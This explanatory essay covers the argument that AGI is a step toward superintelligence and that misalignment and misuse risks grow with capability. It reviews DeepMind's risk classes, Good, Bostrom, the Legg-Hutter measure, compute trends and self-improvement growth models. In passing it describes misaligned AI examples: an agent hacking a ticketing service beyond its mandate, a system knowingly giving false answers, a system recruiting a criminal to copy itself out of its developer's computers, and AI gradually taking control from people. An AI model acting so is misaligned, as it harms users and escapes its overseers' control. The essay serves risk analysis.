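# AGI as a first step toward superintelligence, and how the risks of misalignment and misuse grow with capability

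## What the argument says and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system roughly as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that far exceeds human ability across almost all of them. Some companies that want to build AGI, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, regard it as a point on a scale that continues to superintelligence. They also warn that more powerful AI could do far more harm, either because it has the wrong goals (misalignment) or because people use it for harmful ends (misuse).

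The first of these failures is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something its developers and users did not intend. *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind post by Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), gives the example of an AI system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing service to get seats that other people already hold. The request was innocent and the system was competent, but it used a method the user would never have approved.

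Misuse is the other failure, in which a person or organisation deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm and the system does what they want. Fraudsters already use AI to impersonate people in scam calls, one of the known cases listed in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the post.

### How high the bars stand

There is no agreement on which humans an AGI has to match. OpenAI's February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and Beyond* described systems "generally smarter than humans" without specifying which humans or by how much. Dragan and colleagues require a system to be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Shah and colleagues use a stricter standard, the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A year later, another Google DeepMind team, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues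 (2026), used the term in *From AGI to ASI* for a system at roughly the median human level. Outside the companies, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare AGI with the most competent humans. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, which relays reporting by The Information, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft requires an AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work and to earn a profit of at least $100 billion.

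These differences affect what "past AGI" means. A system that does most mental work about as well as an ordinary person counts as an AGI for Genewein and colleagues but falls well short of Shah and colleagues' definition. Improving on a median-level AGI would at first produce abilities that some people already have, whereas improving on an AGI that matches the best people would immediately produce superhuman ones. The distinction is less clear in practice because current models are much better at some tasks than at others. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks by the time its weakest abilities reach the median.

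Genewein and colleagues use "superintelligence" to mean a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, or hundreds of thousands of years of expert labour, and that finishes at least about ten times sooner. The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010, because with no limit on their tools they could first invent a superintelligence and let it solve the problem, and no machine could ever beat them. The system has to outperform the experts across virtually all domains of human activity. This rules out AlphaGo and AlphaFold, two DeepMind systems that are superhuman at the board game Go and at predicting the shapes of proteins. An AI that matched human experts at everything without surpassing them would lie somewhere between AGI and superintelligence.

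The idea of a single scale is based on a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle specify, with simpler tasks counting for more. Nobody can calculate it for a real system. Genewein and colleagues use it to explain why they need no exact border between AGI and ASI, only a large gap in score. The warning about harm doesn't depend on an exact border either, because a system could fall far short of the tens of thousands of experts and still be dangerous.

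### Five premises

Written out, the argument has five premises.

1. Human level is not a ceiling. AI capability can go on rising after it matches the most capable people.
2. There are practical ways past human level, for instance larger systems, new methods, or large groups of AI systems working together.
3. Progress may speed up, because AI systems can help to build better AI systems, which help to build better ones in turn. This is recursive self-improvement.
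4. Misalignment and misuse stay possible. Greater capability does not by itself give a system the intended goals or keep it away from people with bad ones.
5. The harm that either failure can do grows with capability.

Premises 1 and 2 together support the conclusion that AGI would be a stage on the way to something stronger. They are not equivalent, because a working route past human level would prove that there is no ceiling there, but there could be no ceiling and still no known route. For example, a Moon landing was physically possible in 1900, but nobody had a rocket that could get there.

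Premise 3 concerns only pace. Premises 1 and 2 would be just as true if superintelligence arrived after fifty years of steady work. Acceleration would shorten the time people have, between AGI and something far stronger, to find out what is going wrong and correct it. Rendall and colleagues allow that superintelligence might develop slowly, letting states and societies adapt, or might come much sooner through an intelligence explosion, in which recursive self-improvement compresses years of progress into months or less. They cite the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* as one of the strongest pieces against such an explosion. If Thorstad is right, premise 3 is doubtful, but the other four are largely unaffected. The one overlap is with premise 2. Evidence about AI research done by AI bears on both premises, because such research could take AI past human level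 as well as speed up progress.

Premise 4 is independent of the first three, since the hacked cinema seats and the scam calls require neither superintelligence nor acceleration. Its two halves are also independent of each other, and solving one may worsen the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks and that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what people want can do it for the wrong people. They argue that some approaches to alignment would not, in principle, raise the risk of misuse, but they think many current techniques plausibly do.

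Premises 4 and 5 alone support the conclusion that failures become more damaging as systems improve, even below human level. If premise 2 is false and AI stalls near the human range, the conclusion still applies up to that point. Premises 1 and 2 extend it to superintelligence, which, under premise 3, might arrive with little warning.

Premise 5 is about the size of the harm, not its probability, and expected harm is the product of the two. If a new generation of systems could do ten times the damage, but better safeguards cut the chance of a failure to a twentieth, expected harm would fall by half. The conclusion that total risk rises therefore also requires that safeguards will not improve fast enough to compensate, and much of the disagreement is about whether they will. The words "may" in premise 3 and "possible" in premise 4 also limit the conclusion, because premises about what could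 happen justify preparation but do not amount to a forecast.

### From Good to OpenAI

The statistician I. J. Good had the central idea by 1959, when he described a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that would be good enough to design a better one (quoted in Shah et al.). His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is the classic statement. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design still better ones, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

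Good's machine outperforms every individual, which puts it above most definitions of AGI, but it does not have to outperform a whole research field, which Genewein and colleagues require of ASI. Good thus took premises 1 and 2 as already fulfilled and argued for premise 3. He touches on the misalignment half of premise 4 only in his proviso about docility, and he does not mention misuse in the passage. His abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not calling for delay.

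In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's passage into an argument that critics can challenge one step at a time. He argues that there will be human-level AI; if so, AI above that level will soon follow; and if that happens, AI far above human level will soon follow. "Soon" can mean years or decades. Each step also carries the qualification "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to design other intelligent systems. A war or a deliberate halt to research would presumably count as a defeater. The basic argument concerns only how capable AI will become, not whether it would be dangerous.

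Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the danger to prominence. Shah and colleagues summarise his notion of superintelligence as human-like general intelligence taken to an unimaginable degree. Rendall and colleagues cite the book among works arguing that the first state or other group to reach superintelligence could take over the world. An advantage large enough to overpower all rivals is called a decisive lead.

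By February 2023 OpenAI, a leading developer, was making the argument about its own product. "The first AGI will be just a point along the continuum of intelligence," it wrote, and it thought progress would likely continue from there, possibly at the previous decade's rate for a long time. It named two dangers, a misaligned superintelligent AGI and an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence. These correspond to the two halves of premise 4, since the regime's systems could be perfectly aligned with the regime. OpenAI also granted that progress could hit a wall. It thought an AGI able to speed up its own development might bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and it considered a slower transition easier to make safe. It wrote that it would be delighted if people who thought the risks fictitious were right, but that it would operate as if the risks were existential.

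### Google DeepMind's assumptions and risk classes

In April 2025, Shah and colleagues set out what a developer has to assume to plan for all this. They focus on severe harm, meaning harm consequential enough to significantly damage humanity. The usual engineering method of releasing a product, watching for problems and fixing them does not work for harms on that scale. They give the example of Manhattan Project scientists, who worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis before any test.

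The argument rests on five assumptions. The first is that developers will keep building the most capable systems within the present paradigm, using more computation and data, learning and search, and more efficient algorithms. The second is that capability will not stop at the level of the most capable humans. The third is that timelines are uncertain, and very capable AI by 2030 is plausible. The fourth is that automated research could set off accelerating growth. The fifth is that progress will be approximately continuous, with no large jumps in general capability as long as the inputs, chiefly computing power and research effort, grow gradually.

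Three of the five assumptions overlap with the premises. The assumption about human level is premise 1, the continuing paradigm is one version of premise 2, and acceleration is premise 3. The other two determine what sort of plan makes sense. Short timelines favour safeguards that developers can add to existing methods immediately. If progress is continuous, developers can test those safeguards on each generation of systems before a much stronger one exists.

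Capability can grow continuously relative to inputs and still accelerate in calendar time. Ten modest steps that take ten years at one pace might take ten months at another. A developer would then get its warnings in the right order but have very little time to act on any of them. Shah and colleagues therefore expect AI systems to take over more and more of the safety research as well.

Shah and colleagues also rely on continuity when they defer the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. Their plan covers systems at the 99th percentile, and they assume that superintelligent capabilities will be foreseeable before they arrive. If that assumption is wrong, the deferral is the plan's weak point. They say that a switch to a different paradigm would force them to rethink the approach fundamentally.

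They sort the ways in which AI could cause harm into four classes.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | A system gives convincing answers that it knows to be wrong |
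| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | An agent running a power grid overloads a line, unaware that the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and no single one is at fault | AI gradually takes over political and economic responsibilities until people lose control |

The classes are defined by who, if anyone, intends harm, because hostile people and hostile systems require different defences. "Knowingly" here covers any cause of the harmful output that lies in the system or its training, even one that the system could not put into words. The classes can overlap, as when a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help copy it out of the developer's computers.

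Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They leave out structural risks, which they argue often need new norms and institutions that no single developer can supply. They also leave out mistakes, because ordinary safety engineering handles them fairly well and a more capable system should make fewer of them. Mistakes are therefore a partial exception to the argument that risks grow with capability, although each one can do more harm once systems act in the world by themselves.

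One of OpenAI's two dangers, an autocratic regime that builds its own superintelligence and uses it against its rivals, fits this scheme badly. Misuse in the table goes against the developer's intent, but here the regime is the developer. The broader definition of misuse, any deliberate use of AI to cause harm, does cover the regime. The regime would also fall under a concern that Shah and colleagues themselves raise under misuse, that automation may concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls the systems.

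### Later versions

OpenAI has since said, in a post reported by The Decoder, that it now expects AGI to come through continuous, incremental improvement rather than one dramatic breakthrough. It wants to learn about safety from experience with existing systems, which, The Decoder remarks, also suits its commercial strategy. OpenAI cited its 2019 decision to hold back the language model GPT-2 as an example of the excessive caution its earlier view had encouraged. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disputed this, arguing that the staged release of GPT-2 had already followed the gradual approach.

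The change is smaller than it sounds, since the 2023 post already placed AGI on a continuum and described a gradual transition as preferable. It doesn't affect the five premises. AGI could arrive gradually while progress still accelerates, and neither misalignment nor misuse requires a sudden breakthrough.

In 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a range of possible outcomes for premise 4. At the optimistic end, current methods of training on human feedback are largely enough to align AI; at the pessimistic end, effective oversight of a superhuman system is impossible. The risk of misuse remains even in the optimistic case. Shah and colleagues cite Anthropic's account for the view that nobody knows how hard alignment will be. The account differs from OpenAI's 2023 post much more in how explicitly it treats the odds of misalignment than in what it says would follow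 from misalignment.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, argue that one of the two dangers makes the other more likely. A state that fears a rival will gain a decisive lead has a reason to race, and racing puts pressure on safety practices, which makes people more likely to lose control of the resulting system altogether.

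## Why progress may continue past human level

Machines overtook the best people in some individual fields years ago. When DeepMind's AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game surprised expert commentators and turned out to be highly effective. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him it was creative. Human skill was clearly not the limit in Go. Surpassing people in general ability is harder, because a system has to do better than them at almost everything.

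### Where AI stands in 2026

By 2026, AI had achieved results well beyond board games, and Genewein and colleagues list several recent ones. AI runs constructed a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. Another run produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. AI also translated Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, into a different programming language in under two weeks. It found nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them.

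The Bun translation mainly demonstrates speed, since programmers could have done the same work with more time. A new proof, if correct, is better evidence that AI can exceed people, because it settles a question nobody had settled before. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warns that the manuscripts without a formal proof could contain errors.

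The same models remain weak at continual learning, tasks with very long contexts and robust planning, according to Genewein and colleagues. A model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed once developers release it. After six months on a project, the model may have good notes to consult, but it has not learned the job as a new employee would. Current models also struggle to make reliable decisions in interactive environments. It is hard to say how far along the scale they are, because they can contribute to research mathematics and still fall short of an ordinary person at other tasks.

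### The Legg-Hutter measure

The Legg-Hutter score offers a way to compare systems with such uneven abilities. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, now both at Google DeepMind and among the co-authors of *From AGI to ASI*, set it out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

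Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. One example is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads up, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after several rounds and change its guess.

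V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect in the environment μ. The measure includes only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Σ means that we multiply each environment's weight by its V and add up the results for all computable environments.

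Some weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose to weight them by simplicity, following Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. A person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the four numbers and gives 58 next.

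IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it plays chess superbly but can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps statistics on which actions brought rewards would score higher, because it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with experience so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general. Legg and Hutter did not know how a human would score. They allowed that a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for information from the senses.

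The measure supports the first premise, that human level is not a ceiling. The formula does not refer to people, and Genewein and colleagues point out that some algorithms approach AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computation. It gives much less support to the second premise, because the brute-force versions of those algorithms need rapidly growing amounts of computation for each modest gain. The measure is also not a usable test. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from it is not straightforward, since even unlimited computing time would only bring the estimate closer and closer to the true value.

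### Is intelligence one quantity?

The most damaging technical objection comes from one of the measure's inventors. K depends on the reference machine, roughly the programming language used to write the descriptions. Changing the language changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a translation program, and in 2007 Legg and Hutter considered this minor. But the weights are powers of two, so a difference of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^100. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that, depending on the reference machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum and any computable way of behaving can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

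In one construction by Leike and Hutter, the reference machine assigns a very high weight to an environment that permanently stops all reward once the agent breaks some arbitrary rule. AIXI then follows the rule, however silly, as long as the expected reward for doing so is reasonable. They conclude that the Legg-Hutter score is "entirely subjective". Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice. To address this, they suggest training systems on as much data as possible from sources that people care about.

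Others doubt that performance across all computable worlds is the right measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights given to those environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of roads, although Google's driving software would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. Genewein and colleagues reply that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with an AIXI that has already seen the same training data.

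A more general objection is that intelligence is a collection of different abilities that no single number can represent. Genewein and colleagues partly accept this. Two systems with the same score may be good at almost entirely different tasks, and progress may be uneven. Statements such as "twice as intelligent as a person" are therefore meaningless without a choice of how to weight the abilities.

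Whether a system counts as superintelligent depends much less on how tasks are weighted. If one system does at least as well as another on every task, it ranks at least as high under any weighting. A system that beats large groups of experts at virtually everything nearly meets this condition, so only a weighting concentrated on the few exceptions could rank it below them. The objection therefore makes the middle of the scale vague, including the point where AGI begins, but it does not show that people are at the top.

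### What digital minds gain from computing power

Developers have a complete description of an AI system in code, but nobody has one of a brain. They can therefore run the system faster or slower, pause it, copy it and move it to better hardware. Genewein and colleagues argue that the resulting advantages over people grow with computing power.

Speed is the most obvious reason progress may continue past human level. Language models can already process several books in seconds, and more hardware can make a system think faster or pursue more lines of thought at once. An AGI that reasoned no better than one person but ran a hundred times faster could do a century of thinking in a year. More hardware also expands memory. Existing models have memorised large parts of the internet, and the amount of material they can process at once can grow far beyond what a person can manage.

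Training another human specialist takes years, but a copy of an AI system has everything the original has learned and is ready as soon as there is a computer to run it on. Copies can also share what they learn afterwards by exchanging complete records of their experience, and identical copies can pool the adjustments that learning makes to their parameters. People have to compress what they know into speech or writing, and some of it gets lost.

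These advantages have limits. A record of someone else's decisions can lack the causal information that a learner needs to make good decisions of its own. Brains may also be more energy-efficient, because analogue computation can in principle use less energy. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by N. Lawrence that humans benefit in part from communicating slowly, because it forces them to form compact, abstract models of the world. A machine that can exchange data much faster has less need for such models and might never develop them.

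### Three routes upward

Genewein and colleagues describe three ways from AGI to superintelligence that do not require AI to improve itself: larger scale, new methods, and groups of AGIs that work together. Recursive self-improvement is a fourth and could speed up the others. Progress can happen on all four at once.

Of the ways to improve AI, increasing scale has the longest record. The performance of language models has followed approximate power laws, in which each tenfold increase in computation, data or model size reduces the prediction error by about the same proportion. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, takes the smoothness of these curves as evidence against a sudden intelligence explosion. That is a fair point about the pace of progress, but a smooth curve is not evidence that progress will stop at human level.

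The curves don't show how a lower prediction error translates into useful ability. Scale also works badly with poor methods. Even in chess, strong engines succeed because they can judge which few continuations deserve attention, and a program that tries to search them all fails. Similarly, the language model Chinchilla outperformed larger models that had received too little training for their size. Letting a trained model use more computation on each answer also helps, but with current models the benefit levels off fairly soon.

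New methods could remove such limits. Some would extend the present approach, for example by letting a model learn continually, work with unlimited context, or use an internal model of the world to plan. Others would replace it, perhaps with hardware that works more like neurons or with learning by trial and error from the start. Researchers are already working on the extensions with the largest models, and Genewein and colleagues think some of them are necessary even for AGI. Replacements are nearly impossible to forecast. A breakthrough could bring superintelligence closer, but without one, capability could stall for years.

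The third route is through large groups of AGIs, which might achieve things that none of their members could alone, as companies and research fields already do. No individual system would have to become smarter than an AGI. The group could be organised as a market, in which specialised systems buy and sell services, or under central direction. Human organisations need layers of management partly because a chief executive cannot talk to every employee, a limit that would mostly not apply to an AGI in that position.

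It is unclear how much a group of AGIs would gain from working together. Human groups benefit from working in parallel and from having members who know different things. A million copies of the same system could do plenty of work in parallel, but would perhaps differ little in what they know, and they may all make the same mistake or persuade one another of a falsehood. When each step of a task depends on the one before, extra copies help much less, and making the copies faster helps more than adding to their number. Genewein and colleagues leave open how a group's ability depends on its size, although they find it hard to believe that millions or billions of much faster AGIs would not amount to superintelligence.

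### How many copies could run

The scale and group routes both depend on effective compute, computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends of roughly the past decade. Each year, a dollar bought about 1.5 times as much computing power, investment in hardware grew about 2.5-fold, and algorithms became about 3 times as efficient. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by about 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10.

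At that rate, effective compute grows by a factor of 100,000 in five years, or about 180,000 without the rounding. If the computation needed to run one copy of a given system changes only through gains in efficiency, the number of copies that can run grows by the same factor. Using the rounded figure, a developer that could run 1,000 copies of its first AGI could run 100 million five years later.

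If yearly spending stays constant, only hardware and algorithms improve. Together they multiply the effective computing power a dollar buys by 4.5 each year, and Genewein and colleagues use a factor of at least 4. At a factor of 4, the developer with 1,000 copies would have about a million after five years for the same money. A job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $1 million in five years and just under $1,000 in ten.

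| Assumption | Growth per year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 10 times | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |
| Investment stays constant | 4 times | About 1,000 times | About 1 million times |
| Only hardware improves | 1.5 times | About 8 times | About 58 times |

The results depend heavily on the yearly factor. Some estimates put the gain from algorithms at 6 times a year instead of 3. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), cited by Genewein and colleagues, puts growth in the AI "population" at about 25 times a year. At that rate, each initial copy would become nearly 10 million in five years. As a rough check, the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year since 2023, depending on the study, though part of that fall is due to competition between sellers.

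The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. If a better system needs a hundred times as much computation per copy, the same computing power can run only a hundredth as many copies. Developers will also use some of the new computing power for research and for generating training data. Above all, the number of copies does not measure ability. As compute grows exponentially, capability will grow exponentially too if it is proportional to compute, but only linearly if each equal step in capability requires ten times more effective compute. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody can yet tell which is closer to the truth.

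### Data and money

Language models learn from text that people have written, and the supply of good text is growing more slowly than the amount needed to train them. One estimate is that developers will run out later this decade. Simply training models on text from earlier models doesn't solve the problem, because experiments have found that performance then stagnates or gets worse.

A system can produce training data that is better than its own first attempts. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself. It used search to find better moves than it would have chosen immediately, then learned to choose those moves without the search. Language models can similarly use extra computation on a problem, keep the good answers and train on them. They can also gather data by acting in simulations or in the real world. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and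 what should we do about them?* (2025) cites the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton, who expect major progress from data that systems gather by acting.

This works best when there is a reliable way to tell a good answer from a bad one. Brookings noted in July 2025 that the gains from using more computation on each answer were largely confined to science, mathematics, logic and coding, where the answers are clear. The mathematical and programming results of 2026 also came from subjects with clear answers. The reply is therefore convincing for such subjects, but much less so for areas like political judgement. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it.

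Money and energy are a more direct limit. Larger systems need chips, electricity, suitable sites and rare materials, and moving data between thousands of chips can take longer than the calculations. The investment trend looks particularly hard to sustain. If spending keeps multiplying by 2.5 each year, a company that spends $10 billion on hardware this year would spend nearly $1 trillion a year five years from now.

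Higher returns from AI could pay for some of that growth, and better algorithms could reduce the need for it. As the table shows, even with constant investment, the number of copies could increase a thousandfold over five years if algorithms keep improving. Costs are therefore much more likely to limit the largest training runs than the wide use of abilities that already exist.

Shrinking gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, reflect the test's limits more than the return on research spending. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains had to shrink as models approached the top. A better test would need to measure ability above human level, and nobody has yet built a practical one for general ability. El Louadi relies on MMLU to argue that money is already buying less progress. He compares a rise in yearly research and development spending from $52 billion to a projected $250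 billion with a fall in MMLU gains from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

### Limits of the current method

Many AI researchers doubt that scaling up current approaches will produce AGI. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of 475 researchers thought this unlikely or very unlikely. The association's report cites weaknesses in areas including planning, generalising beyond the training data, continual learning and causal reasoning.

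Yann LeCun, a leading computer scientist, is among the best-known critics. In a 2023 paper with Jacob Browning, which Brookings quotes, he argued that a system trained only on language "will never approximate human intelligence", however long the training lasts. On this view, most of what people know about the world does not come from words, and an AI has to learn it by interacting with the world directly. In 2024 he said that general intelligence would take years, maybe decades, and would not arrive as a single event. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) reports that he still does not consider language models a viable path.

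Both the survey and LeCun's argument are about enlarging text predictors. A researcher can agree with them and still expect machines to pass human level by another method, and LeCun recommends one. Genewein and colleagues also accept that enlargement alone will not produce AGI. Developers no longer rely on it alone. They also train models by trial and error on artificial tasks, let them use software tools and give them more time for each answer. Over the past year, these later stages of training have begun to take more computation than the initial training on text.

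The main disagreement is whether these additions overcome the weaknesses or only hide them. Brookings stated in 2025 that larger training runs had hit a wall, citing the modest improvement in OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The results of 2026 make it hard to argue that progress as a whole had stopped, but they do not show that the method has no limit. If it has one, the second premise depends on new methods and groups, and the timing becomes much harder to predict.

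### Can AI form new concepts?

A deeper objection is that AI systems learn from human concepts and may be unable to form their own. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier and attribute it to Alexander Lerchner, one of their co-authors. He argues that computation only manipulates symbols, and that it takes an experiencing agent to first connect those symbols to physical reality. If he is right, current systems owe their superhuman results to speed and memory, and remain limited to the concepts people have given them.

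Suppose developers trained a modern model on as much text as today, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. The model seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. In 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar test of whether an AI with the information available to Einstein could come up with general relativity. He said that AI at the time clearly could not.

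The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas in new ways, making discoveries within an existing framework, and creating new frameworks. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI's achievements so far, including AlphaGo's 37th move and AlphaFold's protein structures, mostly belong to the first two kinds rather than the third, which includes relativity and quantum theory.

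Still, the pre-Newtonian comparison is harsh, because no single person could have gone from the physics of 1600 to general relativity either. That took many people three centuries of observation, argument and experiment. A fairer test would give a large group of AI systems instruments, laboratories and time, but nobody has run one. Learning through interaction with the world, which LeCun recommends as a remedy for a different problem, might also let AI form concepts from raw data.

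If the barrier is real, Genewein and colleagues still think collectives could go far beyond AGI by being numerous and fast. They would be very good at using existing ideas but might be poor at replacing them. Progress that depended on new concepts would also have to wait for physical experiments, since an AI can propose a law of nature in seconds but can test it only as fast as the chemicals or organisms involved allow.

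The philosopher Shannon Vallor, also cited by Brookings, goes further, arguing that general intelligence requires sentience, which language models lack. That objection depends on the definition of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues define AGI and superintelligence by what a system can do, so a system without feelings could meet either definition unless some task turns out to require them.

### Limits on any intelligence

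Even a superintelligence could not do everything. No signal travels faster than light, erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only a limited amount of information. Building things takes time and materials. Imperfect measurements limit how well anyone can predict the weather or an economy, and some experiments have to run in real time because no simulation is precise enough to replace them.

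Mathematics also imposes limits. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. No program can determine for every other program whether that program will eventually stop. Many solvable problems would take impossibly long to solve exactly.

These limits apply to people as well, and none of them falls at the level of human ability. We can also infer little from them about what a superintelligence could achieve. Provably perfect chess, for instance, would require a search too large for any foreseeable computer, yet programs have beaten the best human players for decades by approximating it. Genewein and colleagues think researchers may be able to find out whether a good approximation exists for a harder problem, such as curing ageing, only by looking for one.

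## How AI that does AI research could speed up its own progress

Larger scale, new methods and groups of AGIs could take AI past human level even if people kept doing all the AI research. If AI systems do the research instead, each advance can help produce the next one. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how much research capacity each improvement adds and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

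### Once round the loop

Suppose a developer has an AI system that can do the work of its human researchers. Thousands of copies propose changes to the training method, write the code, run experiments and keep the changes that work. The next system may be better at research, or it may be equally good but need less computing power, so the developer can run more copies on the chips it already owns. Either way, the next round starts with more research capacity than the last.

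This version of the loop needs only software. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe two others that involve hardware: AI could design better chips, and AI-controlled robots could build more chip factories. Much of the debate is about software because it can be improved without building new factories.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that neither half of the loop works automatically: a system can improve at general tasks without improving at whatever is holding research up, and more research doesn't always produce a better system. Shortages of computing power or data could also slow the loop, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) takes into account.

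A feedback loop can sustain growth without accelerating it. Savings that earn compound interest at a constant 3% a year take about 23 years to double, every time. Growth accelerates when each doubling takes less time than the one before. World population grew this way for most of the past two thousand years. It took 1,100 years to go from 200 million to 400 million, 140 years to go from 800 million to 1.6 billion, and only 40 years to go from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill explain that twice as many people could farm twice as much and also think of better ways to farm. Population growth has since slowed, and they expect any acceleration in AI to end eventually too.

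### The growth model

The standard model of the loop is a single equation:

rate of improvement = k × A^r

A is a number for how good the AI is, k sets the initial pace, and r determines whether progress speeds up. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord explains where r comes from in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The equation adapts a model of research and productivity that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

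rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) measures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress about 1.4 times as fast, because they get in each other's way or make the same discoveries. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers would improve A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, they add the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

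With human researchers, L grows only as fast as developers can hire. With AI researchers, L equals C × A, where C is the computing power available for research and A is how efficiently the systems use it. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of copies. Replacing L with C × A gives A the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is r. If C stays constant, it becomes part of k.

Therefore, r is greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Each improvement supplies more AI researchers but also makes the next improvement harder. Progress accelerates if the extra researchers more than compensate for the difficulty. For example, r is 1.2 when λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, and 0.8 when those two values are swapped.

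The table gives A at different times if k is 1 and A starts at 1.

| Time | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 4.5 | 24.8 | 90.0 | 100,000 |

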